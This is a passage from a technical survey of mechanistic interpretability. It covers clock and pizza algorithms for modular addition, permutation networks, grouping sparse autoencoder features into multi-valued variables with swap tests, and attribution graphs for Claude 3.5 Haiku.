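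The difference matters once a researcher swaps single planes. Merging all values of M*ₖ* into one turns the pizza model into model B, which is harmless only if the strength never affects the output. After the swap from (13, 46) to (10, 10), the pizza model answers 20 and model B answers 0, so the strength does affect the output and model B is too coarse for a pizza network. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem doesn't specify how strongly each frequency contributes, so it isn't wrong here, but it also doesn't predict the result of this swap.

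A more useful causal model might keep the strength as a variable but define it as an unspecified function *g* of *a* − *b*. A constant *g* gives the clock algorithm, and the absolute cosine gives the pizza algorithm. Swaps between inputs with the same sum would measure *g* at each frequency, and hybrids would need no separate category.

The explained variance that Nanda and colleagues reported gives a rough idea of *g* in their network. If a plane followed the pizza formula exactly, a plain wave in *a* + *b* could explain at most 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance along its directions. They measured 93.2 to 98.2 percent, so the strength varied much less than the pizza formula predicts.

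### Shapes made by whole groups of neurons

Whether trained networks contain clocks is a factual question, and choosing a level of detail for describing them can't settle it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that clocks are possible in theory but don't arise in practice. Several of them also worked on the Chinese Remainder account.

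They group the first-layer neurons by frequency. Before the ReLU, each neuron in a group receives approximately cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ), where φ and ψ are constants specific to that neuron. They prove that, under mild conditions on how these constants vary, the group's combined activity takes one of two shapes.

- If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the activity depends only on cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) and sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*). These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, doubled, and the possible points fill a disc.
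- Otherwise, the activity depends on cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) separately. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps both angles.

The clock algorithm would instead require these neurons to receive cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which cannot be written as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on four architectures, including networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In networks that add the embeddings directly and in transformers with either kind of attention, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance within a frequency group, which indicates a disc. In networks that concatenate the two embeddings, four directions each explained about a quarter of the variance, which indicates a torus.

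They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair excited each neuron most. They compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.034 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.172 between ordinary attention and the networks with side-by-side embeddings. In all three architectures with discs, most neurons responded most strongly when *a* was close to *b*.

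This is strong evidence that ordinary attention does not usually pass the MLP a completed angle sum. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer compute the same thing, because the same disc at the ReLU's input can produce different output strengths. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two earlier measures on all combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a sample of 100. The two kinds of transformer overlapped, and neither measure always distinguished them. But the discrepancy in gradient symmetricity was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference in their table.

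They also found some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention whose input includes a wave in the sum as well as the simple form, and they conclude that these networks use attention as a weak nonlinearity. This agrees with the network Nanda and colleagues studied, in which attention heads multiplied waves at two of the five key frequencies and the MLP handled the other three. A network may therefore have to be classified as clock or pizza separately for each frequency.

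For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted holes in the shapes to distinguish circles, which have one, from discs, which have none. Discs in the first layer mostly became circles in later layers, and the logits formed rings. The method sometimes mistook a ring with a small hole for a disc.

### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns the harder task of combining permutations, which are rearrangements of items. Carrying out one permutation after another gives a third. The 120 permutations of five items form a group, as the numbers modulo 113 do, but here the order of the two inputs matters. Three teams trained networks with one hidden layer on this task, and each described the result differently.

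*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that combining two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network would look up the matrices of *a* and *b*, multiply them with its ReLU neurons, and score each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for *ab* combined with the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

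The evidence followed the same pattern as in the earlier work on addition. In the main network, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of two representations, one with single numbers and one with 4 × 4 matrices, and the traces for these two explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The product matrix accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance in the larger group of neurons, but removing that part raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the parts due to the separate matrices of *a* and *b* didn't change the loss.

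Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found that nearly every neuron's input before the ReLU took only a few distinct values. One example neuron detects whether the combined permutation moves a certain item to a certain place. The first permutation moves the item to an intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in some intermediate place to the final place. The item reaches the final place exactly when the two intermediate places are the same. Each permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on its intermediate place, and the contributions cancel when the places match. The permutations that contribute the same value form a coset. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only for mismatches with a positive total, and another neuron with reversed signs is active for the rest. The 25 combinations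 of item and place identify every permutation.

Comparing logits could not have distinguished these accounts. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is the number of items that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace in the first account is therefore the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one, so a network that counts matching places produces the same logits up to a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection.

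They went on to change the trained networks and averaged the results over 128 of them:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99 percent | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1 percent | 4.76 |
| reverse the sign of the contributions from both inputs | 100 percent | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| reverse the sign for the left input only | 0 percent | 22.39 |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 percent | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

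The reversals fit the idea that the neurons check for a total of zero, since zero has no sign. Exchanging the embeddings is weaker evidence, because order matters in this task and almost any account predicts failure. Stander and colleagues emphasize the improvement from using the absolute value, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. But ReLU(*x*) is half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the *x* part can't combine the inputs because it only adds a term for one to a term for the other. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the useful part. Doubling the gaps between logits roughly squares a loss this small, which would give about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the matrix account could probably explain much of the improvement.

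The distinct values are better evidence. A neuron's input is a number for the left permutation plus a number for the right one. With five items there are only 120 of each, so Stander and colleagues could check all of them. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five items and 100 trained on permutations of six, the inputs of over 99.2 percent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, mostly by a factor of more than a million. The matrix account doesn't predict this pattern.

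In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explain why both teams found what they did. The weights contain the representations, but the network applies them to a small set of vectors, B, which the matrices only rearrange. For five items, B can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's value for the left permutation *x* is **b**ᵀρ(*x*)**a**, where ρ(*x*) is the matrix for *x*, **b** is in B and **a** is fixed. Since ρ(*x*) can only turn **b** into one of the five vectors, the neuron's value for *x* takes at most five values, one for each coset.

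Their formula for the logit of answer *z*, given the inputs *x* and *y*, is

−Σ **b**ᵀρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)**b**′ · ReLU(**a**ᵀ(**b** − **b**′)),

summed over all pairs **b** and **b**′ in B. When *z* is correct, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ changes nothing and the first factor is just the dot product of **b** and **b**′. The pairs with **b** = **b**′ drop out because the ReLU gives zero. If the five vectors have length one, every other pair has a dot product of −¼, so each remaining term adds to the logit. For a wrong answer, the matrix turns some **b**′ into a different **b**, and such terms can subtract from it.

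Wu and colleagues tested their account with the compact proofs described in the previous section. Their formula depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so checking one input pair against its 120 possible answers gives the margin of the idealised network for all 14,400 pairs. The proof then only has to bound how far the real network departs from the idealised one. For 45 percent of the networks trained on permutations of five items, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and it ran three times faster than checking every input. They obtained no useful bound from either earlier account.

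This comparison suggests that the unified account is more complete than the two older ones. But a loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The older accounts may still be correct but incomplete, and the 55 percent of networks in which the unified account fell short of 95 percent do not necessarily use a different algorithm.

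## Grouping dictionary features into variables with several values

Researchers could find the variables of a modular-addition network in its weights. Language models are too large for that, so researchers usually start from sparse dictionary features, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of them. A single feature is either off or on with some strength, but an algorithm usually needs variables with several possible values, such as the day a question is about. A list of features for Monday, Tuesday and the other days is not yet such a variable, because it doesn't specify that only one day can be the value at a time, that switching the Thursday feature on means switching the Monday feature off, or what it means when no feature is active.

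A high-level causal model for answering "What day is two days after Monday?" has a variable D whose values are the seven days, a variable for the number of days to add, and a mechanism that counts forward around the week. If a dictionary has one feature for each day, a researcher who wants to combine the seven features into D has to establish that they belong together, define which activations correspond to which day, decide what it means when none of them is active, and set all seven at once when swapping D's value.

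### Finding the members

Features that represent different values of one variable should not be active on the same token. Rare overlap is weak evidence that features belong to one variable, because almost any two dictionary features are rarely active together. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand will both be active by chance on only one token in a million. For a group of features that might represent the day of the week, stronger evidence is that exactly one of them is active on every token that names a day.

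Members of a group may also have related directions. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. But a feature whose direction is similar to a concept's may not respond to that concept, because a sparse autoencoder's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder sets the feature's direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained dictionaries on a toy network whose 22 well-represented concepts were known in advance and matched each concept to the closest dictionary direction. In a poorly trained dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. Some of these inactive features could still steer the output when Bal added their direction to the activation, so a researcher could use them to set a variable's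 value but not to read it.

The members should also have related effects on the output. In questions about two days later, removing the Monday feature should lower the score of "Wednesday", and removing the Tuesday feature should lower the score of "Thursday". These effects should be compared within one kind of question, because removing Monday should lower "Thursday" when the question asks about three days later. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such effects vary by removing one active feature at a time from the language model Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recording the change in the logits. Across three dictionaries, 10,632 features linked to the country of a city had enough data to analyze, and only 25 of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Only three of 239 features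 linked to operations such as copying a word from the prompt had a consistent effect. A feature can therefore belong to a variable even if its effect looks erratic when the researcher ignores the other variables in the prompt.

Most searches for relevant features rank them by how closely their activity follows a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether this predicts what happens when a researcher edits a feature. On four model-dictionary pairs and eleven tasks, they predicted the effect of removing a single feature, first with a linear probe fitted to the feature's activity, then by multiplying the edit by the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which takes one backward pass per prompt. When the removal had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases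 and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones, which probably explains part of its low score.

In an example that Guo and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

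Guo and colleagues also prove that better statistics on ordinary prompts cannot close this gap in general. These prompts show how the output responds only to changes in directions along which their activations vary. If an edit moves the activation in another direction, two networks that behave identically on all the prompts can respond differently.

The gradient is a good filter for candidates but can't replace the swap, because it only describes small changes. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the weekday activation of Llama 3.1 8B in equal steps along a closed curve through the averages for the seven days. When they did this in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. A gradient measured at Monday may therefore understate the effect of a full move to Thursday.

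### From activations to a day

The simplest map gives D the value of the most active feature in the group, provided that this feature's activation exceeds a threshold. The researcher also needs a rule for tokens on which several of the group's features are active, as could happen after "between Monday and Thursday". They can add pairs of days as values, restrict the domain to prompts that name one day, or read the variable separately at each token that names a day.

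The variable also needs a rule for when its features are only weakly active. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts expressing divided confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the split became more even, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 percent smaller than when the prompt committed to one day. If the grouped features weaken in the same way, a high threshold would record "no day" for prompts that leave the day uncertain.

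The whole group can be inactive for several reasons:

- The text names no day.
- A feature outside the group represents the day on this prompt.
- The day is present, but the encoder's threshold for the member is too high.
- The dictionary does not capture the day at all, so the information is in the reconstruction error.

Only the first of these should count as the value "no day". If the researcher includes this value, the high-level model must also predict an output for it. The model could predict that the network answers as it does when the prompt asks "What day is two days after that?" and names no day. To test this, the researcher can copy the inactive group from such a prompt into the question about Monday. If the network still answers "Wednesday" with confidence, some information about the day lies outside the group.

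The words before the day also shift the activations. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week and studied two thirds of them. In the plane of the circle, tokens for the same day scattered around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When they put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23, so the preceding text mostly moves all seven days together. A fixed threshold may therefore misread the day in some contexts. A researcher can check for this by putting all seven days into one sentence and comparing the members' activations.

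### Setting the whole group at once

An activation *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant and a reconstruction error that the dictionary doesn't capture. If the researcher changes the strengths and feeds the decoder's output back into the network, the error is lost, and the output may change for that reason alone. It is better to change only the group:

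h_new = h_base + Σᵢ (fᵢ(source) − fᵢ(base)) dᵢ,

where the sum runs over the members, fᵢ is the strength of member *i* and dᵢ is its direction. The other features and the error keep their values from the base input. When base and source are the same prompt, this leaves the activation exactly as it was, which is a useful check on the code.

The base input is "What day is two days after Monday?" (Wednesday), and the source input is "What day is five days after Thursday?" (Tuesday). If the group carries the starting day D, copying its values from the source run into the base run should make the network count two days from Thursday and answer "Saturday". Because the offsets differ, an answer of "Tuesday" would show that the copy had transferred the source's final answer instead.

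As an example, suppose the seven directions have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154. The Monday feature has strength 4 on the base input, and the Thursday feature has strength 5 on the source input. Suppose also that later layers read the day from the angle of the group's total.

| Edit | Monday | Thursday | Group's total in the plane | Day nearest to this angle | Answer |
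|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | (4.00, 0.00) | Monday | Wednesday |
| switch Monday off | 0 | 0 | (0.00, 0.00) | none | undefined |
| switch Thursday on | 4 | 5 | (−0.50, 2.17) | Wednesday | Friday |
| set the whole group | 0 | 5 | (−4.50, 2.17) | Thursday | Saturday |

If a researcher switches Thursday on without switching Monday off, both features are active. Their directions partly cancel, and the sum points to Wednesday with about half the strength of either day alone. The network answers "Friday", which matches neither Monday nor Thursday. The edit causes this error, so it isn't evidence that the seven features don't encode the day. The edit also creates an off-distribution state, because two day features are never strongly active on a prompt that names one day.

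The same mistake can go unnoticed. If later layers use only the largest of the seven strengths, Thursday's 5 exceeds Monday's 4 and the network answers "Saturday", as predicted. The test passes even though Monday is still active. To detect this, the researcher can check whether the logit of "Wednesday" has dropped as far as the high-level model implies, or run the edited activation through the encoder again and check that only Thursday is active.

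Keeping the error also keeps any information it contains about the old day. To check whether this matters, we can compare the group swap with the edit used by Gupta and colleagues, who subtract the average activation for the old day and add the average for the new day. Their edit changes everything that differs on average between the two days, whether or not the dictionary captures it. If it gives "Saturday" and the group swap does not, the group is missing a feature or the error contains some of the information about the day. If both fail, the choice of layer or token, or the proposed mechanism, may be wrong.

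Hoang and colleagues use both ways of handling the error. When they remove a set of features to test its effect on accuracy, they add the original error back. When they study the effect of a single feature, they compare reconstructions with and without it, neither of which includes the error.

### Wrong labels, splitting and absorption

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a feature responds to the weekend in general, but more strongly to Saturday. Its top examples may all mention Saturday, so a researcher may record it as the value "Saturday" and find no feature for Sunday. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the feature on the same number of prompts for each day and counting weak activations as well as strong ones.

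If a group of features handles six days correctly but has no working member for Sunday, 30 of the 42 swaps between different days can still succeed, giving an IIA of 71 percent. This average hides the gap, but a table of results for every ordered pair of days would show that the failures all involve Sunday.

An accurate description of when a feature is active may not describe its effect. Hoang and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish features that mainly track patterns in the input from features with an understandable effect on the output. Only features that affect the output can make a swap succeed.

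Splitting occurs when a larger or sparser dictionary represents one concept with several features, such as one for Monday in schedules and another for Monday in news reports. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects this with probes that recognise a word's first letter from only the best *k* features. In Google's published dictionaries for Gemma 2, the probe for "L" became much more accurate when it could use two features instead of one, while the probe for "N" barely changed. More sparsity led to more splitting. Splitting does little harm to a variable as long as the map sends all the fragments to the same value and the swap includes every one of them. If the swap removes only the schedule feature, Monday stays active in news reports.

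Absorption does more damage. A general feature stays off on inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific feature represents the concept instead. Bal's summary of earlier work attributes absorption to the sparsity objective, which produces it whenever concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose "Friday" and the shopping event "Black Friday" each need a strength of 3 along perpendicular directions of length one. With a separate feature for each, the total activity on the words "Black Friday" is 6. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. Because training penalises total activity, it favours the single feature, and the Friday feature stays off.

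No member of the group of seven is then active, although the activation contains Friday at full strength. If the researcher swaps in Monday, there is no active member to remove, so the result contains both days. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. A practical remedy is to look for prompts that name a day while every member is inactive, identify which other features are active there, and include the part of their directions that lies along the missing day.

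### Values on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need more than one dimension. Their method for finding such features, which uses sparse autoencoders, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months, although later work disputes this for Llama.

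Each feature in a dictionary is a single direction, so one feature can't represent a circle. According to a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues, cited by Hoang and colleagues, a dictionary can represent the circle either with a few features whose combinations cover the whole shape or with a separate feature for each region of it.

Recording only which features are on can merge many values of a variable, such as a phase variable with 113 positions. Suppose eight features, 45 degrees apart, cover the circle. If two neighbouring features have strengths 3 and 1, their sum lies 10.8 degrees from the first feature's direction. If the strengths are 1 and 3, it lies at 34.2 degrees. The same two features are on in both states, but the states are about seven positions apart. The researcher should therefore define the map on the angle of the sum, or copy the whole plane, instead of treating each feature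 as a value.

The seven days of the week need far less resolution, unless the points between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, in which case the points between two days could stand for times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this and found little support. Adding a time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

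A further test used prompts in which the model had to predict an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

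These results support a variable with seven values, at least at the weekday token in the early layers. When Gupta and colleagues shifted the activation near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly, which they attribute to the short distance to the logits. They also warn that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states that a network uses on real text. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities such as colour may behave differently.

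### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

A group built from one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

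Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They match the features of two dictionaries as well as possible and average the similarity of the matched directions, where 1 means perfect agreement. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest features on each input, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. For example, if 60 percent of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80. The two groups do disagree about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than autoencoders with a penalty on total activity. Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered known features in artificial data better, reaching a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63.

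When a variable has several values, the group of features that represents it may be more reproducible than the individual features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new training run. Stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But in an artificial model with known concepts that span several dimensions, different runs recovered the same subspace and divided it into different features. For example, if a variable's values lie on a circle, a dictionary can place the boundaries between regions almost anywhere and still cover the same plane.

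The researcher should therefore repeat the grouping with a second dictionary, then compare the subspaces the two groups span and the results of the swaps. If swaps with both groups produce the same answers, the claim about D doesn't depend on how one training run divided the plane. A subspace shared between runs shows only that the structure recurs in the activations, so the swap is still necessary.

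### How feature groups score in swap tests

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and continent. For example, the base prompt may ask for the continent of Paris and the source prompt may mention Tokyo. After the swap of the continent feature, the model should answer "Asia". If the base prompt asks for the language instead, the answer should stay "French". The benchmark has three scores:

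- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- Iso is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

Huang and colleagues ran their tests on Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of the entity. They used separate tests for unseen entities and unseen prompt templates, meaning those absent from a method's training data.

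| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| copy the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| mask over neurons, trained on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50 by this formula, since it would get an Iso of 1 and a Cause near 0 on prompts that the model answers correctly. The dictionary features do no better, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage in two ways. Huang and colleagues selected the features with a linear classifier on activations, and Guo and colleagues found that this kind of selection predicts effects poorly. Huang and colleagues also passed the activation through the autoencoder without adding the reconstruction error back, and they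 note that this makes the method less faithful to the model as the error grows.

Including more dimensions in a feature generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, so a larger group is not necessarily better. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, stayed entangled under every supervised method. For such pairs, two separate variables may be the wrong high-level model for this network, however well the researcher chooses the members of each group.

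*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, made a fairer comparison. In one of its two tracks, each method is given a causal model and must find the part of the network that carries a given variable. For dictionary features, principal components and ordinary neurons, the paper trained a mask on swaps to choose which units belong to the variable. The swap then copies all the chosen units at once. The paper used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. DAS was the only method that learned its directions from the causal model.

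The variables included three attributes of cities from RAVEL, the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions, and the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

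| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| dictionary features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

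Dictionary features scored below neurons on all five variables. For the city attributes, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a swap with no effect would score about 50. The average of 50 for the country variable is therefore no evidence that the chosen features represent it. No method gave convincing evidence for the carry-the-one variable, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly.

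These results are evidence against using dictionaries to locate a variable that the researcher already has in mind. They don't test the labels, because the swap copies the activations the source input produces without using a map from features to named values. They also don't show how well dictionaries help researchers find variables that nobody has thought of. DAS can't help with that because it needs a finished causal model.

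The trained masks can also be very large. Hoang and colleagues trained masks for the country variable in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 features. The masks selected 12,900, 3,654 and 2,828 features, depending on the type of autoencoder. Even the smallest mask selected more features than the activation has dimensions (2,304). Between 40 and 59 percent of the selected features had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts, which suggests that many of them are not needed for the variable. A researcher could remove features one at a time and keep only those whose absence changes the result of a swap.

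## From an attribution graph for one prompt to a general causal model

The swaps of feature groups all began with a variable the researcher already had in mind, such as the day of the week. Researchers can also start from an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and estimates how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer. The graph can suggest variables and mechanisms that nobody has proposed yet. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Since a graph covers only one prompt, the researcher has to add most of the values of the causal model's variables and then check them with swaps.

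### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP layer. Each CLT feature also reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the lists of feature activations at each layer, the reconstructed MLP output at layer 3 is

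ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ *a*₁ + W₂→₃ *a*₂ + W₃→₃ *a*₃,

where each W is a learned matrix. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features write to several layers, which shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph omits. If the network itself works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

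The replacement model is the original network with the CLT in place of all its MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add the CLT's error at each token and layer back in as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators (numbers that rescale the residual stream) at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so this agreement is not evidence that the features explain the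 output.

### Edges, influence and pruning

A graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, errors and likely outputs. With attention and normalization frozen, contributions simply add up, so the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*).

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the effect of one unit of *s* on the input of *t*, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a Texas feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.8 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 4 to that feature's input. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it is active.

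The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled weights, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled weights, then B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I contains the influence of every node on every other.

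A small graph with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Texas | "Dallas" 0.9, error 0.1 |
| say a capital | "capital" 1.0 |
| say Austin | Texas 0.6, say a capital 0.3, "Dallas" 0.1 |
| output "Austin" | say Austin 0.7, say a capital 0.2, Texas 0.1 |

The influence of Texas is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. The influence of "Dallas" is 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.538, the influence of "capital" is 0.41, and the influence of the error is 0.052. The two tokens account for 94.8 percent of the total, which is the graph's replacement score. The path from "Dallas" that skips Texas contributes 0.07, or 13 percent of the influence of "Dallas".

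Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80 percent of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98 percent of what remains. This reduces the number of nodes roughly tenfold. On one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from neither errors nor pruned nodes. Because the influence calculation ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

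### What the researcher decides

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine features that play the same role into supernodes. In a prompt that ends "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. The differences between the three might matter on another prompt.

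| Step | What the researcher computes | What the researcher judges |
|---|---|---|
| features | activations on the prompt | the size and sparsity of the dictionary |
| edges | weights, given frozen attention | that freezing attention loses nothing important |
| pruning | influence on the output | the thresholds |
| labels | the texts and output words linked to a feature | what the feature stands for |
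| supernodes | edges between the groups | which features belong together |
| final diagram | nothing new | which paths to show |

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, and they call grouping by hand somewhat subjective. They also don't measure whether the final diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

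Labels can also be wrong. On two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 problems. From text examples alone, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it represents "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". A causal model with the mistaken label would wrongly predict that the feature is active on 27 + 38.

### The Dallas graph as a causal model

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" without going through "Texas".

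The corresponding causal model, leaving out the shortcut, has four variables:

- C is the city in the question.
- S is the state, with 50 values. Its mechanism looks up the state that contains C.
- R is the relation in the question, such as the capital or the largest city.
- The answer is the result of looking up relation R for state S.

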